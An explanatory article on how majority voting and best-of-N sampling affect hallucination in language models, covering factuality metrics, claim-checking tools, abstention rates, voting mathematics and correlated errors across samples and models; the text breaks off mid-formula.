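# Self-consistency and best-of-N sampling against hallucination: why they improve final answers more than long responses

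## What counts as an error in an answer and in a long response

A large language model usually gives different responses to the same prompt. Two techniques make use of this variation. Self-consistency samples the model several times and returns the most common final answer. Best-of-N samples N responses and returns the one that a scorer, often another model, rates highest. Both can reduce hallucination, meaning false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact. How much they reduce it depends on what counts as an error, and graders count errors very differently in a short answer than in a page of text.

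The survey *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts hallucinations by whether they conflict with the user's input, the model's own earlier text, or established world knowledge. Only the last kind matters here. Zhang and colleagues include unverifiable statements in this group, though they acknowledge that other researchers would not. This disagreement affects the measurements because most automatic checkers cannot tell a false statement from one for which they found no evidence.

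### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and randomly draws the next token from them. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

Temperature controls how much the draw favours the top candidates. With z(i) for the score of token i and τ for the temperature, the probability of token i is

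p(i) = exp(z(i)/τ) / Σ exp(z(j)/τ), with the sum running over all tokens j.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example with four candidate tokens whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The top candidate's chance of being chosen is 64% at temperature 1, 87% at 0.5 and 45% at 2. The weakest candidate's chance rises from 0.1% at 0.5 to about 8% at 2. The formula is undefined at zero, so software normally takes the highest-scoring token every time when the temperature is set to 0.

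A sample is one complete response, drawn token by token. Each token depends on the ones before it, so one different draw early on can change the rest of the response. Samples may differ only in wording, or they may differ in their facts. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that when researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, it gave three different titles, all wrong. Lowering the temperature would make such answers more alike, but it would not make them true.

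### One answer or twenty claims

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model answers that the mother of Afonso II, the third king of Portugal, was Urraca of Castile. The right answer is Dulce of Barcelona. The name is the final answer, a short result that a grader can compare with a reference. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the final answer is right, so any explanation around the name has no effect on the score.

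Suppose someone asks for a biography of Afonso II and gets a page with, say, 20 claims, of which 15 are true. A claim is a single statement that can be checked for truth; many papers call it an "atomic fact". The full response is everything the user receives, including all 20 claims. If a grader checks only the mother's name and finds it correct, the page gets full marks despite its five false claims. If the grader requires every claim to be true, the page gets zero, and so would a page with 19 false claims.

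Researchers therefore count claims. Factual precision is the share of claims that are true. With S true claims among T in total,

P = S / T.

Precision alone favours a model that writes very little, so a second measure, factual recall, asks how much true information the response gives. Nobody can list everything that a biography ought to contain, and the usual way round this is to fix a target number K:

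R@K = min(S / K, 1).

F1@K combines the two as their harmonic mean, which is low whenever either of them is low:

F1@K = 2 × P × R@K / (P + R@K), or 0 if S = 0.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, set K to 20 for biographies. With that target the Afonso page has a precision of 15/20 = 0.75, a recall of 15/20 = 0.75 and an F1@20 of 2 × 0.75 × 0.75 / 1.5 = 0.75. The numbers coincide because the page happens to contain exactly K claims. Other versions of the page come apart:

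| Version of the biography | Claims | True | False | Precision | Recall at 20 | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 20 | 15 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Five safe claims only | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Longer and looser | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| As written, false claims deleted | 15 | 15 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

The longer version scores higher than the original on F1@20 even though it contains twice as many false statements. A method can raise this score while increasing the number of errors, so it helps to look at precision and the number of claims as well.

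The choice of K also affects the score. With K at 26, the original page's score drops from 0.75 to 0.65. *HalluLens* (2025), a hallucination benchmark, reports an F1 for GPT-4 Turbo of 95.0 out of 100 at K = 64 and 66.4 at K = 178. Some researchers, dissatisfied with K, use other measures. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) drops recall and reports the number of supported claims alongside precision, while *Beyond Precision* (2026) measures recall against a reference list of facts drawn from retrieved documents.

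### Splitting a text and checking the pieces

Scoring long text claim by claim goes back largely to *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023). They asked language models for biographies of 183 people and had annotators break each biography into short statements, each with one piece of information. Other annotators then checked every statement against English Wikipedia. A model's FActScore is its factual precision, averaged over the biographies it produced, excluding refusals. Whole sentences were too coarse to score because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. ChatGPT scored 58.3% with about 35 facts per biography, so roughly 14 facts in each were unsupported or irrelevant.

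Because annotation cost $4 per biography, Min and colleagues also automated it. A language model splits the text into facts, a search component retrieves Wikipedia passages, and a language model labels each fact true or false.

Wei and colleagues extended the approach beyond biographies in 2024 with LongFact, a set of prompts on 38 topics, and SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. SAFE splits a response into facts and rewrites each one to make sense on its own. It discards the facts it labels irrelevant, then runs several Google searches for each remaining fact and rates whether the results support it. Wei and colleagues also introduced F1@K.

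Splitting a response into separate claims can introduce errors. FActScore can produce a fact such as "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", which nobody can check without knowing which film is meant. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, found that SAFE split one sentence about Longwood House into four overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place", so that a single piece of information counts several times. They also found that it extracted opinions and trivia ("3.2 is a number"). Some statements can't be split without losing part of their meaning. If a victory "solidified" a fighter's reputation, one can confirm the victory and the reputation separately and still not know whether the victory solidified the reputation.

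FActScore checks facts against one Wikipedia page, so a true statement about a film fails if it appears only on the film's page and not on the actor's. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had people check 786 facts using the whole internet. FActScore matched their judgments on 70% of the facts and SAFE on 84%. Zhao and colleagues' own method, BAFE, which searches Wikipedia first and Google second, reached 89%. Min and colleagues had reported that their automatic score came within two percentage points of the human one. Part of the difference between that result and the 70% agreement arises because Min and colleagues' annotators used only Wikipedia, so they also counted true facts missing from it as unsupported. The rest is probably because mistakes in both directions cancel out in an average, so an accurate average score doesn't mean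 the method can reliably identify a particular false sentence.

A more basic problem is that automatic scoring counts a claim as unsupported whether the evidence contradicts it or is merely inconclusive. When Song and colleagues had annotators compare 320 claims with search results, the results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted fewer than 3%, and were inconclusive for nearly all the rest. A reported error rate therefore probably overstates the number of false claims. Amatya and colleagues found the same bias in an audit of 300 claims. Where their two annotators agreed, the automatic checker was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Scoring every method with the same checker helps, but the comparison still depends on the evidence the checker uses. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of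 web search results, precision fell by about twenty points for the methods that wrote at length, and the ranking of the methods changed.

FActScore and LongFact remain in use, often as sources of prompts for newer checkers. OpenAI reported GPT-5's results on both in August 2025. Its chart of those results, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, shows gpt-5-thinking with error rates of 1.1% and 1.4% on the two halves of LongFact and 3.7% on FActScore's biographies. Among research papers, the most common successor seems to be VeriScore, built by Song and colleagues. It extracts only verifiable claims, reads the neighbouring sentences to resolve pronouns, and checks each claim against up to ten Google results. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* uses it, as do Amatya and colleagues and *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs it with GPT-5. Segment-Score, a newer checker from Bhardwaj,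 Kempe and Rudner's *Embedding Trust* (2026), checks each piece of a text using all the preceding text as context.

### Declining to answer

A model can also say that it does not know. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* presents a test of short factual questions that treats "not attempted" as an outcome separate from right and wrong. This third outcome, abstention, makes a single percentage hard to interpret. OpenAI published SimpleQA results for two of its models, and the last two rows below follow from them by division:

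| Share of questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong, of all questions | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong, of questions attempted | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong, of questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. The term "hallucination rate" is ambiguous because papers use different denominators. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) divides wrong answers by all questions, while *Jais 3* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-centred models, divides them by only the questions that the model did not answer correctly. The same gpt-5-thinking-mini answers give a rate of 26% by the first method and 33% by the second.

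A model can also have a low error rate because it declines to answer too often. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a multiple-choice test on Arctic science, ChatGPT Astra had the highest accuracy of the models tested, yet it abstained on 63% of the questions that had a correct option. Evaluations need to report accuracy, error rate and abstention rate together and state the denominator.

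In a long response, a model can abstain by refusing the whole request or by leaving out a claim it is unsure of. FActScore ignores refusals, and ChatGPT refused 14% of the biographies in the original study, so Min and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate and the number of facts alongside the score. Shorter responses also tend to be more precise. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths and measured a precision of 94.5% at about 100 words and 90.5% at about 500. One of the methods that Amatya and colleagues tested had the highest biography precision because it answered in a single sentence, with 0.4 supported claims on average, and its recall was only 0.019.

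The chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), gives measures closer to what a reader of long responses needs. For gpt-5-thinking, 4.5% of claims were incorrect, 4.8% of responses contained at least one major incorrect claim, and the average response had 7.2 correct claims. For GPT-4o, the figures were 12.9%, 20.6% and 6.8. The newer model therefore had a lower error rate without making fewer correct claims per response.

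In the earlier example of Afonso II, suppose a model is sampled twenty times on who the king's mother was. If twelve samples name Dulce and the rest give various other names, taking the most common name gives the right answer. Twenty samples of his biography are twenty different pages, most of them probably with a few false claims of their own, and the user still receives only one. Sampling more makes the answer more accurate, but it does not clear the biography of false claims.

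## How majority voting works on final answers

In 2022 the usual way to get a language model through a maths problem was chain-of-thought prompting. The prompt contains a few worked examples, and the model imitates them by writing out its reasoning before it answers. Researchers normally ran the model at temperature 0, so each question got one chain of reasoning and one answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, replaced that single chain with a vote among many. Their method works like this:

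1. Prompt the model to reason first and to end with a fixed phrase such as "The answer is".
2. Sample several responses, at a temperature high enough for the reasoning to vary. Wang and colleagues drew 40 per question, at a temperature of 0.7 for their largest models.
3. Extract the final answer from each response and discard the reasoning.
4. Return the answer that occurs most often.

With a(i) for the final answer of sample i, and m samples in all, the method returns

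argmax over a of Σ 1[a(i) = a], with the sum running over i = 1 to m.

The term 1[a(i) = a] is 1 if sample i gave the answer a and 0 otherwise. The sum therefore counts the votes for a, and "argmax" picks the answer with the highest count. People call this majority voting, although the winner only needs more votes than any other answer, which can be less than half.

In one of the original examples, the model has to find the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, one after 20 miles and the other 15 miles before the end. At temperature 0, the model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. One sampled chain subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60 and got 25. Another worked out that the second stop came at mile 45, subtracted 20, and also got 25. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that, in general, different correct lines of reasoning end at the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different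 answers. This does not hold for every question.

The method needs no training and no second model. Weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to that response made almost no difference (74.1% with weighting and 74.4% without on one test), because the model gave its responses similar probabilities.

### Extracting and counting the answers

Voting requires software that can tell when two answers are the same. Wang and colleagues therefore limited the method to questions with a fixed set of possible answers, and noted that open-ended text would need another measure of agreement. Universal self-consistency is an attempt to provide one by having a model read all the samples and pick the most consistent.

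Even short answers can be hard to match. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) describes an algebra question on which four samples from a small maths model gave 11/2 and nine gave 5.5. Both are right, but the software counted them as different answers and split the vote. On a set of 500 competition problems, the same model scored 54.9% with nine votes when a maths parser read its answers. The score fell to 37.4% when the software read only the last boxed expression in each response, because more than a third of the responses had no usable one.

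Some samples contain no readable answer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines majority voting so that the software drops these samples before counting and breaks ties by a fixed rule. Dropping them can account for most of the apparent gain from voting. On a set of true-or-false logic questions, Vicuna-13B, an older open model, was right in 42.3% of its samples and 75.9% of nine-sample votes. When Gui and colleagues counted the unreadable samples as votes for one shared wrong answer, the voting score dropped to 45.4%. About 30 of the 34 points gained had therefore come from ignoring unreadable samples rather than from outvoting wrong answers.

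### The text beside the answer

Majority voting counts only the final answers, so a sample with errors in its explanation still gets a full vote. Wang and colleagues asked a model whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States. In one sample, the model correctly answered no and explained that the Georgia city has about 88,000 people and the one in New York about 95,000. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that neither number is quite right, but the sample still counts as a full vote for "no".

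Users often want an explanation along with the answer. If the software shows them this sample, they get a right answer and two false claims. Hariri and colleagues treat choosing an answer and presenting a rationale as separate operations, and voting only chooses the answer. Checking the steps requires another method, such as training that rewards individual reasoning steps.

### Why the most common answer is often right

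Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one in 60% of its samples. With 11 samples, the vote is right if at least six of them are:

P(vote is right) = Σ C(11, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11−k), with the sum running over k = 6 to 11.

Here C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of 11. The sum comes to about 75%, rising to about 98% with 101 samples. Adding samples lowers accuracy if the model gives the right answer in only 40% of them. The vote is then right about 25% of the time with 11 samples and 2% with 101.

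The calculation assumes independent samples, which is reasonable here because the software draws each response afresh from the same probabilities. But the chance of being right differs from one question to the next, and an average hides this. A model might be right in 60% of its samples on a test of yes-or-no questions. If it is right 60% of the time on every question, enough votes will bring its score close to 100%. If it is always right on 60% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, voting will leave its score at 60%.

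When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win with well under half the votes. It wins more easily when the wrong samples disagree with one another. Gui and colleagues illustrate this with a pool of 20 responses, eight of which give the right answer. The software draws nine at random, takes a vote, and breaks ties at random.

If all 12 wrong responses give the same wrong answer, the right answer needs at least five of the nine votes. Of the 167,960 ways to draw nine responses from 20, 34,420 include five or more right ones, which gives 20.5%. If the 12 wrong responses all differ, two right ones are enough to win, because no wrong answer can get more than one vote. A single right response ties with the eight others and wins one time in nine. Those cases add up to 97.8%. Intermediate splits follow from the same kind of counting:

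| How the 12 wrong responses divide | Accuracy with nine votes |
|---|---|
| All give one wrong answer | 20.5% |
| Two wrong answers, six responses each | 53.7% |
| Three wrong answers, four responses each | 70.3% |
| All different | 97.8% |

In every row, a single response drawn from this pool is right 40% of the time. Voting either halves that accuracy or more than doubles it, depending on how the wrong responses are split among different answers.

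Gui and colleagues prove that these two extremes are the limits for any pool. With R for the number of right responses among k drawn, voting accuracy lies between

P(R > k − R) + ½ P(R = k − R) and P(R ≥ 2) + P(R = 1) / k.

The lower limit applies when all the wrong responses agree, and the upper limit when they all differ. This is because splitting a wrong answer's votes between two wrong answers can make it easier for the right answer to win, but never harder. We therefore can't tell how well voting would have done from a log that records only whether each response was right.

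In practice, the right answer often wins without a majority of the votes. The study used about 1.4 million public responses from 24 configurations of recent reasoning models, which Hariri and colleagues had released. Across 104 combinations of model and test, voting scored a median of 5.8 percentage points higher than a rule requiring the right answer to get more than half the votes.

### How much voting gains

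The best-known result is from 2022. PaLM-540B, then Google's largest language model, scored 56.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, at temperature 0. With a majority vote over 40 answers, it scored 74.4%. A version of GPT-3 rose from 60.1% to 78.0%, while the much smaller UL2 rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%.

Majority voting improved accuracy less on questions that depend more on knowledge. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from multiple documents, PaLM-540B answered without access to the documents, and its exact-match score rose from 28.9% to 33.8%. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, its score rose from 79.0% to 80.7%. Wang and colleagues found that five or ten samples usually produced most of the improvement.

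These models are now far out of date, and so is the size of the GSM8K gain. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared one sample with a majority vote over 512 samples, using newer models and much harder tests. These included AIME and HMMT, which are mathematics contests for school students, and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each.

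| Model | Test | One sample | 512 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | HMMT 2025 | 51.9% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | GPQA Diamond | 68.9% | 72.2% |
| DeepSeek-8B | GPQA Diamond | 62.8% | 72.5% |

So voting still helps models that reason at length, at least on tests where they still have room to improve. Each contest figure is based on only 30 problems, so a gain of 14 points is about four problems. Voting also takes a great deal of computation. Fu and colleagues report that raising the smaller Qwen3-8B from 68% to 82% on AIME 2025 took 511 extra responses per question and 100 million extra tokens.

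Majority voting can add little when a model already scores near the top of a test. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025), it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 98% to 99.6%, at about 15 times the cost of a single response. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points on HotpotQA from 20 samples, which is one question out of the 250 tested.

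Loo also saw Flash-Lite's MATH-500 score drop beyond 15 samples, and argues that extra samples can harm a model on problems it already solves. The evidence for this is thin, because the drop was slight and a second call to a model picked the winner instead of a vote count. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, counted votes, with eight samples per problem from eight open models. The chance that voting gave a wrong answer to a problem the model mostly got right was at most 0.2%.

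The share of errors removed may be a better measure of voting's benefit than the points added. In the same experiment, voting on MATH-500 added 3.5 points for models that answered without extended reasoning and 1.1 points for models that used it. The reasoning models started at around 95%, so they had far fewer errors left to fix. In both groups, voting removed about a quarter of the remaining errors.

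Votes beyond the first few improve accuracy much less. Gui and colleagues tested four configurations of recent open models on SuperGPQA, a large set of graduate-level questions that mostly have ten options, and found that going from 9 votes to 17 added between 0.19 and 0.56 percentage points. Scores with nine votes ranged from 39% to 66%, so the gains were not small because scores were already near 100%.

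### When the average rises and most questions get worse

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured the effect of voting on each question in GPQA Diamond, drawing 64 samples per question from two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, but it lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama.

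Both results can hold because the losses are mostly small and some of the gains are very large. Consider ten questions with four options each:

- On six of them, 20% of the samples are right and one wrong answer is more common. Voting takes accuracy on each from 20% to about zero.
- On three, half the samples are right and the rest are split among the other options. Voting takes accuracy on each from 50% to nearly 100%.
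- On the last one, the model is never right, and voting changes nothing.

The average rises from 27% to 30%, even though accuracy falls on six questions out of ten. Voting can't lower accuracy on a question by more than its single-sample accuracy, which is usually low on a hard test. In Bahuguna's data, the largest gains were 66 points for Qwen and 70 for Llama. The worst losses were 47 and 46 points, so the right answer must have appeared in nearly half of the samples for those questions and still lost the vote.

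The count of worsened questions includes any fall, so a drop of one point counts the same as a drop of 40. Someone who asks such a model a random question from this test is still slightly better off with voting. The count does show that on most of these questions the model's most common answer was wrong, so drawing more samples could only make voting more likely to select it.

Neither model was trained to reason at length, and Llama's starting score is barely above the 25% expected from random guessing. DeepSeek-8B, a model of similar size with that training, gained nearly ten points from voting on the same test in the table above. Althoubi made a cleaner comparison by switching the reasoning mode of Qwen3-8B on and off. Fewer than half of the eight samples were right on 47.0% of GPQA Diamond questions without reasoning, and on 33.9% with it. Averaged over five tests and two model sizes,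 the share of such questions fell from 36.9% to 13.6% with reasoning.

Voting can do harm on those questions, so it should do harm less often as models improve. The questions that remain may be harder for voting to get right, because reasoning also makes a model's wrong answers more alike. When only a minority of samples were right, voting still produced the right answer 14.4% of the time for models without reasoning and 9.8% for models with it, though that difference could be due to chance.

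### Trying to tell when to trust the vote

If voting helps on some questions and hurts on others, one remedy is to predict which questions it will help. Bahuguna estimates that choosing the best number of samples for each question would add roughly 10 to 14 points over a single sample. Bahuguna tested two automatic rules, or gates, that make this choice without knowing the right answers.

The agreement gate draws eight samples. If at least six agree, it returns their answer; otherwise, it takes a majority vote of 64 samples. Its accuracy was 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, compared with 36.9% and 31.3% when always using 64 votes. It had little room to do better, because an answer that wins at least six of eight samples will usually also win a vote of 64 from the same model. But it used fewer samples, averaging 40 per question for Qwen and 46 for Llama.

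Agreement was a poor guide to accuracy on these questions. When at least three-quarters of Qwen's samples agreed, their answer was right 52.5% of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, slightly lower than on the questions where its samples agreed least. Wang and colleagues had found a strong correlation between agreement and accuracy on GSM8K, so an agreement threshold that works on easier problems may not work on harder ones.

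The entropy gate uses the entropy of the model's token probabilities, which is low when the model puts nearly all the probability on one token and high when it spreads it over many. If the average entropy of four samples is low enough, the gate returns their most common answer. Otherwise, it takes a majority vote of 64 samples. On 151 of the questions, the gate matched the 64-sample vote almost exactly for both models, even though Bahuguna had tuned the threshold on those same questions. This is because Qwen's responses averaged about 600 tokens, only one of which was the answer letter, so the average entropy mostly measured how predictable the prose was.

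Measuring confidence at the answer letter did not solve the problem. Even when one of Qwen's samples contradicted the most common answer, Qwen typically gave that sample's letter odds of at least 780 million to one over the next best option. Among samples for the same question, the data did not show that Qwen was more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. Bahuguna did not build a gate on this signal, so a cleverer rule might still get something useful from it. An earlier version of the study attributed the failure of both gates to one general cause, but the current version withdraws that explanation and does not explain why agreement failed.

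A vote can also give confident samples more weight. Althoubi tried seven such schemes with eight models on five tests, and none of the 280 combinations significantly beat a plain vote. The weighted and plain votes picked the same answer 98.5% of the time. Fu and colleagues likewise found that weighting by average confidence changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

Discarding samples has a larger effect. When Fu and colleagues kept only the 10% of responses with the most confident final stretch of reasoning, DeepSeek-8B's accuracy on HMMT 2025 rose from 69.6% to 83.9%, but GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 92.9% to 88.9%. A user could not know in advance whether the filter would help a particular model on a particular test.

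Weighting or filtering the votes cannot help when none of the samples contains the right answer. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) gave three open reasoning models 150 questions from mathematics contests held in 2025 and 2026. With 16 samples per question, the vote was right 78.4% of the time, and the right answer appeared among the samples 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was among the samples in 43% of cases and missing from them in the other 57%.

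Getting past that limit requires new answers. Ma and Zhang generated eight more responses per question and replaced the vote's winner if enough of them agreed on a different answer. More reasoning from the same model hardly ever changed the result. When the vote was wrong, the new responses usually either confirmed it or failed to agree on an alternative. Having the model write programs and running them worked better. Requiring six of the eight programs to agree corrected 2.6 wrong votes per 100 and overturned no correct ones. Responses from a more accurate model corrected up to nine per 100, but no combination of two models clearly beat using the more accurate one alone.

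## Why repeated samples can agree on a falsehood

Suppose a model writes twenty biographies of Afonso II, and software takes a vote on his birth year and his mother's name. Nine biographies give the correct year, 1185, and the other eleven are spread over seven wrong years, so the vote returns 1185. Only four biographies give the correct mother, Dulce of Barcelona, while sixteen name Urraca of Castile, so the vote returns Urraca. Urraca was his wife, so texts about him often mention her, which makes the mistake easy.

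Voting can filter out the wrong birth years because they vary from sample to sample. Naming the wrong mother is a stable error, meaning a false claim that recurs in most or all samples for the same prompt. Voting selects that claim, and a majority of sixteen to four makes it look well supported.

### Stable errors in larger models

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) put each question to a model once at temperature 0, then drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. They called a wrong first answer a self-consistent error only if all 15 samples matched it in meaning. If even one sample differed, they called the error inconsistent. The error about Afonso's mother would therefore count as inconsistent, even though voting still gives a wrong answer.

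This test covered nine Qwen and Llama models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, using trivia and science questions. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than the smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Voting can therefore fix a smaller share of a larger model's errors. The models date from 2024, and the counts depend on the settings. A higher temperature would probably have produced more samples with different answers, and so fewer self-consistent errors.

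Detectors that treat disagreement among samples as a warning sign also tend to miss self-consistent errors. Semantic entropy, one such detector, groups the samples by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. Tan and colleagues scored detectors by how often they rate a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across four models and two datasets, semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

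That collapse follows almost directly from the definition, because a wrong answer on which every sample agrees looks at least as safe as any right answer. The drop in other kinds of detector is more informative. Probes are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. When trained and tested on questions from the same dataset, they scored 0.86 to 0.96 on inconsistent errors and 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent ones. The activations therefore hold some evidence of the error that the samples do not show. Adding a probe on a second model that read the first model's answer raised the scores on self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93.

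### A fixed preference for one wrong answer

Wrong samples can agree because the model tends to give one particular wrong answer to a question, so independent samples keep producing it. They might also agree more often than this fixed tendency would predict, because something else links the samples in a batch. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the agreement the fixed tendency can explain.

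They used several batches of samples for each question. Their measure, coverage, works as follows:

1. Take a batch whose most common answer is wrong, and record the share of samples that gave that answer.
2. From the other batches for the same question, estimate how often the model is right and which wrong answers it favours.
3. Simulate new batches by drawing every answer independently at those rates.
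4. Keep the simulated batches with a wrong winner, and record the winner's share in the same way.
5. Divide the average simulated share by the average real share.

If wrong winners take 80% of the votes in real batches and 60% in simulated ones, coverage is 0.75. A coverage of 1 means a fixed preference is enough to produce all the agreement.

| Models | Test | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 in three sizes | GPQA Diamond | 0.81 to 0.93 |
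| GPT-4.1 in three sizes | AIME | 0.59 to 0.78 |
| Five open-weight models | GPQA Diamond | 1.00 to 1.01 |
| Five open-weight models | AIME | 1.01 to 1.06 |

The values slightly above 1 are a side effect of estimating each preference from only three other batches. Zhang and colleagues reproduced them with artificial data in which they fixed the preference. They also ran a simulation that spread wrong answers evenly over the options. It reproduced only 34% to 55% of GPT-4.1's agreement, so much of the agreement depends on the model favouring particular wrong answers.

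The data can't show that GPT-4.1's samples are correlated in a way that the open models' samples are not, because the sampling methods also differed. The GPT-4.1 answers come from a public dataset released with *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), for which 53 people in a graduate course each wrote their own prompts. The open models all received one fixed prompt at temperature 0.7.

Differences between prompts could lower coverage even if the samples were independent. Suppose half of the prompts lead the model to answer 12 almost every time, and the other half 15. Each real batch is then nearly unanimous. But the estimated preference is about fifty-fifty, so the winner of a simulated batch gets little more than half the votes, and coverage is not much above 0.5. When Zhang and colleagues let the preference vary from batch to batch, the simulated batches agreed even more than the real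 AIME batches did, which is consistent with differences between prompts but does not prove that they are the cause.

The same data suggest that a model can repeat an error throughout one batch of samples and not make it in the next. For GPT-4.1 mini, the most common answer differed between two batches of 50 samples for the same question on 40% of GPQA Diamond questions and 82% of AIME questions. Even when at least 98% of a batch agreed, the most common answer changed 17% of the time on GPQA Diamond. Rewording a question may therefore be a better check on a near-unanimous answer than sampling the same prompt again, though the dataset does not record exactly what differed between the batches.

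The open-weight result is easier to interpret. Samples from one prompt behave like independent draws from an uneven probability distribution, which is consistent with Bahuguna's finding that voting lowered accuracy on most of the questions in a hard test. The result doesn't explain why a model is more likely to give a particular wrong answer, but Tan and colleagues suggest that common misconceptions in the training data may be one cause.

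### Asking several models

A different model might not prefer the same false answer. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers more than 350 models, found much more overlap. Zhang and colleagues cite its finding that two models agree 60% of the time when both are wrong. More accurate models shared more of their errors.

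The 9.6% and 60% figures differ partly because they define agreement differently. The 9.6% figure counts only cases where both models give the same wrong answer in every sample, on questions with many possible wrong answers. On a multiple-choice test with three wrong options, two models that both guess wrong will agree a third of the time by chance.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on only 84.3%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help because the models' errors are correlated.

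That conclusion is too strong. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models and scored almost ten points above their average accuracy of 0.746. It lost to the best model partly because the weakest models, with accuracies below 0.6, had equal votes. The 98.4% figure is also weak evidence of what the models know, because each question had four options, and 15 independent random guessers would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time.

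Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025), in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, got better results by choosing the voters more carefully. They split about 40 samples per question evenly among the models in a team and compared the vote with giving all the samples to one member. On 11 sets of reasoning and knowledge questions, they examined 586 teams whose members were strong and similar in ability:

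| Compared with | Average change in accuracy | Teams that improved |
|---|---|---|
| The best member | +1.3% | 92% |
| The median member | +3.7% | 99% |
| The worst member | +9.7% | 100% |

The gain over the best member is small but fairly reliable, and getting it does not require knowing in advance which member is best. The models were open, with 6 to 141 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for today's strongest systems. Till and colleagues point out that several models that share a mistake can outvote one with specialist knowledge.

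Without such selection, a vote beats the group's best member much less often. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, formed every group of two, three or four from 30 models and tested them on 356 multiple-choice questions. In all 31,900 groups, some member was right on questions that the best member got wrong. Yet voting beat the best member in only 9.98% of the three-model groups. That comparison is a little unfair to voting, because Kim identified the best member with hindsight. When Kim chose the best member on half of the questions and compared on the other half, the figure rose to 18.71%.

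A theorem in *Odds Law* (2026) shows when adding voters stops helping. It separates the influences that all voters share from the random variation in each vote. As the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance that the shared influences push each voter's accuracy below one half. If a common misconception does this on 8% of yes-or-no questions, the majority will be wrong on about 8% of them even with a huge number of voters. If the shared influences never push accuracy below one half, the vote still approaches the right answer, but more slowly.

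How much more slowly depends on how strongly the voters' errors are correlated. With n voters and an average correlation ρ between their errors, the committee holds about as much independent evidence as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

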